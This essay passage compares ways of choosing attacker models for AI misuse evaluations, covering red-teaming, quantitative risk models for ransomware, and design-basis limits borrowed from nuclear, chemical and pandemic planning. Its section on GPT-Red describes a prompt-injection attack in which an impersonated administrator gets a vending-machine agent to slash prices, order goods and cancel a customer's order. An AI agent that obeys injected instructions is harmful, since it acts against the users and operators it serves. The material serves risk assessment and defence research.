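These systems are also old. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Scale AI gave six newer systems 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse. The worst performer, an open-weight system, gave an actionable offensive answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier system did so less than 16% of the time, and the two best did so less than 1% of the time. It is hard to tell how much the newer systems have improved, because Scale's count would exclude many of the harmless-looking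 answers that Lukošiūtė and Swanda counted as compliance.

### A decade of attacks that few people used

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also argue from the history of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an AI system misreads them. Researchers often construct them using the system's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on adversarial examples in image classification. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which a malicious actor used gradient-based examples to cause harm in a working product. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

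*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it either, so defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and provide very little protection.

The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals may have had little to gain from fooling an image classifier in those years, and victims might never learn why a system had made a mistake. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that the risk could grow as vision systems take control of machines. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) proposed a more modest standard, that anyone studying an attack for security reasons should describe at least one convincing situation in which it would matter. That standard still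 allows research on attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

### The attacker in GPT-Red

OpenAI built several of these limits into GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction an attacker plants in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it will obey the attacker instead of the user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that they tailored the threat model to a realistic attacker.

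GPT-Red can change one thing the agent reads through its tools, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It can't touch files the agent is supposed to trust, such as the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is going to replace, and it can try its attack on the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns no reward for it. Without those checks, it could learn to win by editing things no outsider could reach.

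GPT-Red is in other ways stronger than most real attackers. After a trial attack, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and it often sees the probabilities the target assigned to each fragment of text. Training it took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their main tests overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out the protections around the deployed system. They made the attacker realistic mainly in what it can change, whereas OpenAI's test of gpt-oss gave its attacker the weights.

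GPT-Red also attacked a real target, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### What each attacker still lacks

Two attackers with the same access to an AI system can gain very different amounts from it because they start with different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder to reach a gate, which is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. The attacker's skills, money, materials and contacts are the rungs they already have, and an AI system may add some of the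 missing ones.

AI can carry out most of the steps in a hacking operation because the whole operation takes place on computers, but a novice in biology who has excellent laboratory guidance still lacks materials, equipment and hands-on skill. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The researchers needed expert knowledge, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Similar tools might therefore help a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider much more than a novice.

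An ordinary person seeking a nuclear weapon lacks enriched uranium and specialised facilities, and AI can supply neither. A state with scientists and civilian reactors is much closer to a weapon, and could use help with centrifuges, reactor analysis or procurement. A realistic evaluation of nuclear risk would therefore assume the attacker is a state, while a realistic hacking evaluation might start with a novice. CSIS recommends measuring what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the AI system.

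Oathout and colleagues apply a similar idea to single conversations by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives working code for an attack only has to find a target, whereas an explanation of the attack leaves them to write the code as well.

### When attackers change

Preparing for today's attackers gives them a reason to change their methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. Some had seemed strong only because they made the standard attacks fail, and new attacks worked against them.

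The GPT-Red study contains a more recent example. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, resisted every attack in a set that human red-teamers wrote for a 2025 competition. On harder attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, it succeeded between 50% and 89% of the time. They chose some of those attacks for their strength, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But a developer who tested only against the 2025 attacks would have seen a perfect score.

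Supporters of realistic testing can reply that testers should copy an attacker's goals and budget but let the method vary. Let g(m, d) be what an attacker expects to gain from method m against defence d, and let c(m) be the method's cost. The attacker chooses the method with the highest profit, g(m, d) − c(m). Suppose phishing earns 5 and costs 1, while breaking into a server earns 6 and costs 4. Phishing makes a profit of 4 and the server only 2, so the attacker uses phishing and investigators record only phishing. If a new filter cuts the earnings from phishing to 2, the profit from phishing falls to 1 and the attacker switches to the server.

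A red team could anticipate a new method of attack if it copied the attacker's budget and goals rather than last year's emails. It would have to estimate the gains and costs of methods that nobody has used yet, which is where the record of past attacks helps least.

Costs can also change without any new defence, because AI systems improve. If an AI system could find out a dog's name for a tenth of a cent, the attack on a million bank customers would cost $1,000 and make a profit of $99,000. Oathout and colleagues note that AI systems completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. By then, a profile based on attacks from late 2023 would have been badly out of date. Anthropic had disclosed that a state-sponsored group used its coding tool against about thirty organisations.

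Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators have to set priorities because they can't test everything. They are answering the suggestion that evaluators should test capabilities broadly, as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will become dangerous. Their answer is reasonable for researchers choosing their next project, but a developer who publishes a system's weights can't take them back if the first serious incident shows that the priorities were wrong. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models if testers state them fully and ground them in reality.

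### When "realistic" means "convenient"

Testers may also call an attacker realistic because that attacker is easy to imitate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose techniques partly because a program could grade the answers. As a result, none of their 100 prompts covers breaking into a network or moving between machines once inside, both of which matter in real intrusions. Scale AI's test of September 2026 used only single-message prompts, although the company's roadmap had ranked longer conversations above them a year earlier. Single-message prompts are much easier to run on six systems and compare.

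Wang and colleagues ask testers to report how the red team differs from the real attacker in skill, resources and motivation, and how the test differs from real use. They also warn against trusting the failure rate, because it depends on which attacks the team tries. A team that tries one attack, succeeds and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 attacks that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, even though the system is just as vulnerable. Reporting the differences from real attackers and real use helps readers interpret a convenient test, but it doesn't tell them what a harder test would have found.

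Some attackers are too capable for testers to imitate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses red-teaming AI companies themselves against attackers who want to steal a system's weights. Companies can hire teams that imitate persistent criminal groups and some capable state-linked ones, but the most capable states are far better at such attacks than any conventional red team. Companies also often give red teams too few resources or forbid certain kinds of attack, which can give the companies a false sense of security.

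## The case for weighing several threat models by probability

A developer who doesn't know whether novices, criminal gangs or states will misuse a system can put all of them into one calculation. The developer lists several threat models, gives each a probability, and estimates how much harm each would cause under each possible decision. If p(b) is the probability that behaviour model b is true and L(a, b) is the loss from action a in that case, the expected loss from a is

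E[L(a)] = Σ p(b) L(a, b),

summed over every b on the list. The developer then picks the action with the smallest expected loss.

People who favour this approach think the other two discard information. A developer who plans for the strongest adversary treats a one-in-ten chance of attack the same as a one-in-a-million chance. A developer who plans for the expected adversary may ignore most of the expected harm. Suppose novices will certainly do $5 million of damage, and there is a 1% chance that a state-backed group does $2 billion. The group accounts for $20 million of the $25 million expected loss.

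Two actions can have the same expected loss even if only one risks a catastrophe. A certain loss of $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $10 million, but the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is $10 million for the first and $1 billion for the second. Someone who couldn't recover from the larger loss should also compare actions by their average loss in the worst cases.

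### A risk model for ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The attackers range from amateurs sending phishing emails to states conducting espionage. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual loss. The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds.

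One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. In the baseline, AI gives the group no useful help.

To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person groups with the right level of skill, and that 40% of those go after firms of this size. Of the remainder, they estimate that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a range from 1 to 40. (The ranges here run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.)

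They estimate 150 attempts a year from a group's working hours, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep the group together. They settle on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

An attempt succeeds only if the group completes every step:

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
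| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Each probability assumes the group has completed the previous step, so multiplying the most likely values gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times. Roughly 30% of victims pay, so about 38 of these attacks would bring in a ransom.

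If we take the high end of every estimate instead, we get about 8,500 successful attacks, or 67 times as many. That assumes eleven separate estimates are all at the top of their ranges. Murray and colleagues avoid this assumption by using Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each quantity from its range, calculate the loss, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of losses. In each run they take all the values from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

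### How a test result enters the model

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rank the tasks by difficulty and describe an AI system by the hardest task it can complete. Experts then estimate each quantity for attackers helped by that system.

Suppose, as an invented example, that experts think a system able to complete a certain task would raise an attacker's chance of running malicious code from 50% to 65%. If the other estimates stay the same, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to 8.3%, and the number of successful attacks rises from 128 to 166. In practice, the same test result would change several other estimates too.

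There are no data on how much solving a Cybench puzzle improves a gang's chances, so the numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people for estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity and level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

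This was too expensive to do for all nine models, so for the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. Murray and colleagues compared its estimates with those of the human experts on the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher.

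In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. Across the models, neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. If that is right, a developer can't choose one attacker to represent the rest, which supports listing several.

In the other two models, which cover espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce risk, for two reasons. The imaginary experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had raised its average. The second reason is an artefact of the method and is not evidence about attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

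Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities. A developer choosing between published weights and a monitored interface would need to add the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, because without it the models would give the same risk estimate for both options. They say this probability would be easy to include as another factor, but they left it out because attackers could still get around the safeguards on the best systems.

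### Which assumptions are worth investigating

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on each assumption. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest at their most likely values. Applied to the ransomware baseline, it gives these numbers of successful attacks a year:

| Assumption changed | At its low end | At its high end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 13 | 511 |
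| Attempts per group | 48 | 320 |
| Running malicious code | 51 | 230 |
| Breaking in | 53 | 192 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 46 | 164 |
| Gathering the data | 107 | 135 |

The number of groups matters most here, and capability tests don't measure it. When Murray and colleagues varied everything at once and included the damage per attack, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in any of the nine models.

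An assumption can change the result a lot without changing the decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each successful attack costs $1 million, that an AI system would increase the number of attacks by 30%, and that identity checks on users would prevent half of that increase. At the baseline of 128 attacks, the checks prevent about $19 million of harm a year. If they cost honest users $10 million in lost benefits, they are worth having.

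The checks aren't worthwhile if the baseline is below about 67 attacks. Research into how easily gangs gather data can't change the decision by itself, because even the low estimate of that ease leaves 107 attacks. Research into the number of groups could change it, because a single group would carry out only 13 attacks.

The value of information is how much better the developer expects to do by learning something before deciding. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one group, a 60% chance of ten and a 20% chance of forty. With one group, the checks prevent only $1.9 million of harm and so waste $8.1 million. A study that revealed the true number would have a 20% chance of saving that amount, so it is worth at most $1.6 million a year. The same probabilities give an average of 14.2 groups, so a developer who assumed the most likely number, ten, would underestimate the expected harm by about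 30%.

Tests also provide information, though less than a perfect study would. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and treat the highest level that testers detect as a lower bound. When the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of detecting that a system at level y has passed a threshold y* is

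1 − e^(−k(y − y*)),

where k measures how sensitive the tests are. With k = 0.5 and a system two units past the threshold, the tests detect the danger 63% of the time. A developer who thought there was a 20% chance of such a system, and otherwise expected one below the threshold, should lower this to about 8% if the tests find nothing. The tests were worth running if the developer would act differently at 8% than at 20%.

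Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the currently estimated level of danger and tests for more severe capabilities. If all of it went to the first kind, a sudden jump in capability could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What developers publish

A developer who has estimated the risk still has to say how much risk is acceptable. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' published policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

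The median score was 16% for identifying risks, which includes building risk models, and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A policy that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54% overall but only 39% for analysis and evaluation, so developers couldn't fix that weakness just by copying one another.

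SaferAI also produced this assessment, and three of its authors worked on the cyber risk models, so the criteria unsurprisingly favour quantified risk. The assessment scores what developers have written down, and some may do more modelling in private. But outsiders can't check a private model or point out its wrong assumptions.

### When the experts may be wrong

Critics can object that multiplying guesses only produces a guess that looks more precise, and the ransomware model partly supports them. If about 3,000 people carry out these attacks, one published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean each person made about 500 a day. Murray and colleagues thought this rate was implausibly high and suspected that such statistics count every phishing email or scan as an attack.

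Their estimates also depend on one another. They estimated 350 attempts a year from the number of successes, assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. But the most likely values for the steps give a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 550 attempts, above the top of their range.

Experts also have trouble with the task. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate a third of its size. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, though even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the group was right.

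One reply is to use a range of probabilities and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and would prevent an attack that would cost $20 billion. The precaution is worth taking if the annual chance of the attack is above 0.05%. Experts whose estimates run from 0.1% to 5% disagree by a factor of 50, but they should all support the precaution. If one expert's estimate is 0.01%, the decision changes within the range, and the developer has to narrow the range or use another rule, such as minimising the greatest possible loss.

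Forecasters can also make predictions that others can score. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* set out nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

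Publishing predictions about the first attack in advance makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they saw it coming. But these predictions are of little use for calibration until the attack happens, and one attack would test many of them together, so a good result could owe a lot to luck. They also concern how an attack would happen, which helps more with choosing behaviour models than with giving them probabilities. If forecasters instead predicted the next year's number of ransomware groups, they could score their forecasts every year and use the results to correct a model like SaferAI's.

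A more mathematical reply lets the developer distrust the probabilities by a controlled amount. The developer considers other probability assignments q besides the original p, looks for the one that gives the greatest expected loss, and subtracts a penalty for how far q is from p:

max over q of [E_q(L) − λ D(q‖p)] = λ ln Σ p(b) e^(L(b)/λ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of losing nothing, the expected loss is 1. The formula gives 1.7 when λ = 100, 18 when λ = 20, and 54 when λ = 10. As λ falls towards zero, the result approaches the worst case of 100.

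The right-hand side of the formula is an entropic risk measure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, shows that a worst-case stress test for AI agents in finance is equivalent to a version of this measure that stays consistent over time. A developer can therefore change λ to move between weighing threat models by probability and assuming the worst. But the developer still has to choose λ, and in the example the answer ranges from about 2 to more than 50 depending on that choice. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and describe calibration as the central open problem.

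### Threats missing from the list

The penalty can't help with an attack that nobody has thought of. If a behaviour model has zero probability under p, any q that gives it positive probability has an infinite penalty, so that behaviour model doesn't affect the result, however large its loss.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limitation of current analysis of catastrophic AI risk is that analysts can't list all the harms they would like to give probabilities to. By contrast, someone assessing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Adding an "anything else" category to the list of AI harms doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how large a loss to assign to it.

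SaferAI's models have a similar problem even with attacks that people can imagine. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers do this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any increase due to AI still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the number of attacks from scratch. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

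Testing against the strongest adversary faces the same objection, since the argument for it also works only if the real attacker is on the list. But someone who adds up probabilities may be more tempted to treat the total as complete.

Carpenter and colleagues propose adding to the list on a regular schedule. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes that haven't happened, and insurance underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the wind's speed and direction.

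That exercise estimated how much the attack would cost, which insurers can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, but not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to estimate likelihood too, though for attacks with AI the underwriters would have little more data than SaferAI's experts had. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend keeping the underwriters separate from the writers, which should at least help when a vivid story seems more likely than it is. They expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because the underwriters can question each step when a story spells them all out.

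## The case for a worst case with stated limits

A developer can also assume the worst within limits that it writes down in advance. It chooses a set of threat models S, for instance every attacker who has up to $1 million and no help from an employee, and explains why it drew the line there. For each action a, it finds the greatest loss that any member of S could cause, and it takes the action for which that loss is smallest. In symbols, it chooses a to minimise

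max over b in S of L(a, b).

The invented losses used earlier for the strongest adversary show that the limits can change the decision. A developer who plans for all three attackers withholds the system, because withholding has a loss of 6, compared with 9 for the monitored interface. If S excludes the state-backed group, the interface's greatest loss falls to 5, and the interface becomes the best choice.

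Supporters of this approach think it keeps the useful part of each alternative. An attacker limited to $1 million can defeat only some safeguards, so testers can still tell good ones from bad ones. Within the limits, the attacker is assumed to do whatever causes the most harm, so the developer isn't relying on attackers to behave as they did last year. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how likely each threat in S is, which SaferAI's experts found difficult to do for ransomware gangs.

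The guarantee is easy to state. If an action loses at most t against everything in S, a greater loss can happen only if the real threat is outside S, so

P(loss > t) ≤ P(real threat is outside S).

The developer has replaced many probabilities with one, the probability that the true state lies outside the stated limits. Statisticians have methods for choosing limits that keep this probability small, but the methods need data. A developer who wants to offer the interface could also justify doing so by declaring unfavorable states out of scope, so the limits need a justification that doesn't depend on the result.

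### From the credible accident to the specified attacker

Early US regulators judged a proposed reactor site by the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that anyone considered believable. That left companies and regulators to argue about what was credible. From the late 1960s regulators relied instead on design-basis accidents, specified accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. The best known is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Engineers have to show that the emergency cooling would work after such a break, but nobody has to show that the break is likely.

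The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had an equivalent for deliberate attacks in its regulations since 1979, called the design-basis threat. It describes the attackers against whom a plant's physical protection must defend "with high assurance". *Purpose and scope*, in the government's online copy of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the wording in force in July 2026. The attackers have military skills, are willing to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They have silenced automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They may have an accomplice inside who disables alarms or joins the fighting, and they may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several. The plant must also prepare for a malicious employee, a truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyberattack.

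The NRC thus limits the resources that attackers are assumed to have, and the plant must assume they use them as destructively as they can. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the size of their bombs in restricted documents, so an outsider can see from the public wording what kind of limits it has set but can't judge whether they are high enough.

The list contains no attack by aircraft, an obvious candidate after September 2001, because the NRC considered stopping hijacked planes a job for the military and the aviation authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes a 2009 rule that nonetheless required plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for limiting fires. Requiring plants to plan for the warning and the damage, but not to repel an airliner, is a reasonable way to treat a threat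 just outside a boundary. It costs far less than full protection and leaves plants much better prepared if the boundary turns out to be wrong.

The NRC's commissioners set the boundary, not the companies that pay for the guards. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) shows that four commissioners approved the last major revision, while a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved part of it and disapproved part. The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), didn't come out until five and a half years after the attacks of September 2001. The NRC had partly filled the gap in April 2003 by ordering plants to prepare for a stronger attacker.

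### Two scenarios for a chemical plant

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines its worst case by quantity and conditions. Its rule on chemical accidents covers plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances. According to guidance from SCDHEC, South Carolina's former health and environment agency, the plant must assume it loses the greatest amount held in any single vessel or pipe.

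Suppose a plant has three tanks of chlorine, holding 20, 10 and 10 tonnes. Under the rule, its worst case is the release of all 20 tonnes from the largest tank within ten minutes. An earthquake that broke all three tanks would release 40 tonnes, but the plant doesn't have to analyse that. According to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, the plant must also assume that the chlorine escapes at ground level, in hot weather and a light wind, which disperses gas slowly. An older US rule on environmental impact statements required a worst case without such limits, and the government dropped it in 1986.

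The plant then calculates how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a set concentration, which the rule calls the endpoint. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* defines the worst case as the scenario with the greatest distance to an endpoint. The largest tank isn't necessarily the worst case, since a smaller one under higher pressure or nearer the fence may threaten more people. If the worst case wouldn't affect any place where the public might be, that part of the plant can qualify for the lightest set of requirements. This is the same dominance argument, applied to a set of scenarios that an inspector can check.

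SCDHEC's guidance lets the plant count only administrative controls, such as a written limit on how full a tank may be, and passive mitigation, which works without anyone or anything switching it on. A wall around the tank therefore counts, but a sprinkler system doesn't. In an AI system, the nearest equivalent to the wall is a lack of dangerous knowledge because the system never acquired it, while a filter on its answers or a ban on a suspicious user is more like the sprinkler. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came close to following this rule, because the researchers removed the refusals before measuring what the system could do.

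The EPA also requires the plant to analyse an alternative scenario, which must be more likely than the worst case and, if possible, reach beyond the site. The plant must consider its accidents over the past five years and the failures it found in its own hazard review. For this scenario, it can use typical weather and a release height that fits the accident.

Requiring both scenarios partly addresses the complaint that planning for the worst neglects ordinary attacks. An AI developer could likewise test against the most harmful attacker within its stated limits and a more likely one taken from incident records, like those Google DeepMind used to choose its hacking challenges. The two results would often support different precautions. The developer might use the first to decide whether to publish the weights and the second to decide what its monitoring team looks for each day.

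### A pandemic that fell between two scenarios

The UK government's limits depend more on judgement. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers the most serious risks to the country, and its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version once the government has excluded highly unlikely extremes. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) uses a similar method and adds that such a scenario is not a prediction of the most likely outcome.

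"Plausible" is no more precise than "credible" was for reactors, so a lot depends on who applies it. In a Cabinet Office paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the owner of each risk, usually a government department, is asked to write a "challenging yet plausible" scenario. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities then review it.

This method failed before Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes two relevant government scenarios. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, an outbreak of a new infectious disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. The government had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

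In 2013 an expert committee advised that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but said it could not yet say more about the likelihood or estimate the impact. The Department of Health then based the smaller scenario, its worst case, only on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. It put the toll at 200 deaths despite lacking evidence about how bad the next outbreak could be.

The two scenarios also counted protections differently. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any response, while the 2019 version of the new-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. That assumption was part of the reason the new disease looked small. The EPA's rule about walls and sprinklers would have ruled it out.

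The government assumed that the influenza scenario represented all pandemics. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, well below the figure in that scenario, but it needed different preparations. The Inquiry found that officials hadn't given enough thought to the skills, infrastructure and technology that a different disease would require, including contact tracing on a very large scale. The plan for the deadliest pandemic did not cover a less deadly one of another kind. Similarly, a test against the most skilled hacker may miss the threat from an employee who already has a password.

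Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her unit didn't have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Some witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. The Inquiry disagreed, because SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It had the benefit of hindsight, and it accepted that experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest danger. Still, one more scenario, for a new disease that spreads as easily as influenza, would have filled the gap, and limited capacity is a much weaker objection to planning for three scenarios than to planning for a hundred.

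The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The 2026 register has a scenario for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population has symptoms. The government puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years, which is roughly 1% to 6% a year if the risk is constant. The government assesses malicious risks over two years instead of five because they can change much more quickly.

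People who set limits for AI tests could make the same mistake by basing them on one known attacker. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers usually base their threat scenarios on historical data and on experts' analysis of what future systems will be able to do. Relying on historical data can tie a scenario too closely to the last incident, as happened with SARS. A set that covers every attacker up to a given budget and skill level is harder to write, but it leaves no gaps between examples.

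### Limits in AI security and law

The research organisation RAND defined its attackers by their resources in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how AI companies can stop people stealing their systems. It sorts attackers into five tiers, with rough figures for a single operation:

| Tier | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
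| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND pairs each tier with a level of security that should stop it. When a company says it can protect its weights against the third tier, customers and regulators know roughly which attackers it doesn't claim to stop. The gaps between tiers are wide, though, and an operation with $100 million has ten times the budget of the fourth tier and a tenth of the budget of the fifth. The tiers also describe only attackers trying to steal weights, and someone who could never do that might still misuse the system through a public chat window.

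The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves more of the boundary to the developer. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter's appendix on testing requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the system. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential misusers and how the developer expects people to use the system. Testers might adjust the computing budget, the tools, the prompts or the amount of extra training.

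The first requirement pushes testers to try everything, and the second specifies whose methods they need to try. If the potential misusers are amateurs with a chat window, the second requirement doesn't call for retraining the system. If the developer publishes the weights, the potential misusers include people who can retrain the system, so a test without retraining isn't enough. Each developer has to work out who its potential misusers are. In its assessment, SaferAI asked Microsoft who its potential misusers were.

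Signatories also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the margin must account for gaps in earlier evaluations and weaknesses in the safeguards. For example, if a developer would otherwise restrict its system at a 20% success rate on some harmful task, a margin of five percentage points means restricting it at 15%. The margin protects against errors in measuring a known threat, but not against an attacker the developer left out, because there is no test score to apply it to.

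California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, limits what counts as a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and the type of threat. It defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an AI system will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a system that escapes its developer's or user's control.

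In ordinary legal use, something is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position should have anticipated it. Courts usually decide that afterwards, and officials and investigators can see the same event very differently, as in the argument over the "black swan". A developer who wants to know today whether to test against an attacker with $10 million won't find the answer in the statute. The advantage of the word "foreseeable" is that what it covers can change without an amendment. Once someone publishes a new kind of attack, similar attacks become foreseeable, while RAND's budgets stay the same until RAND changes them.

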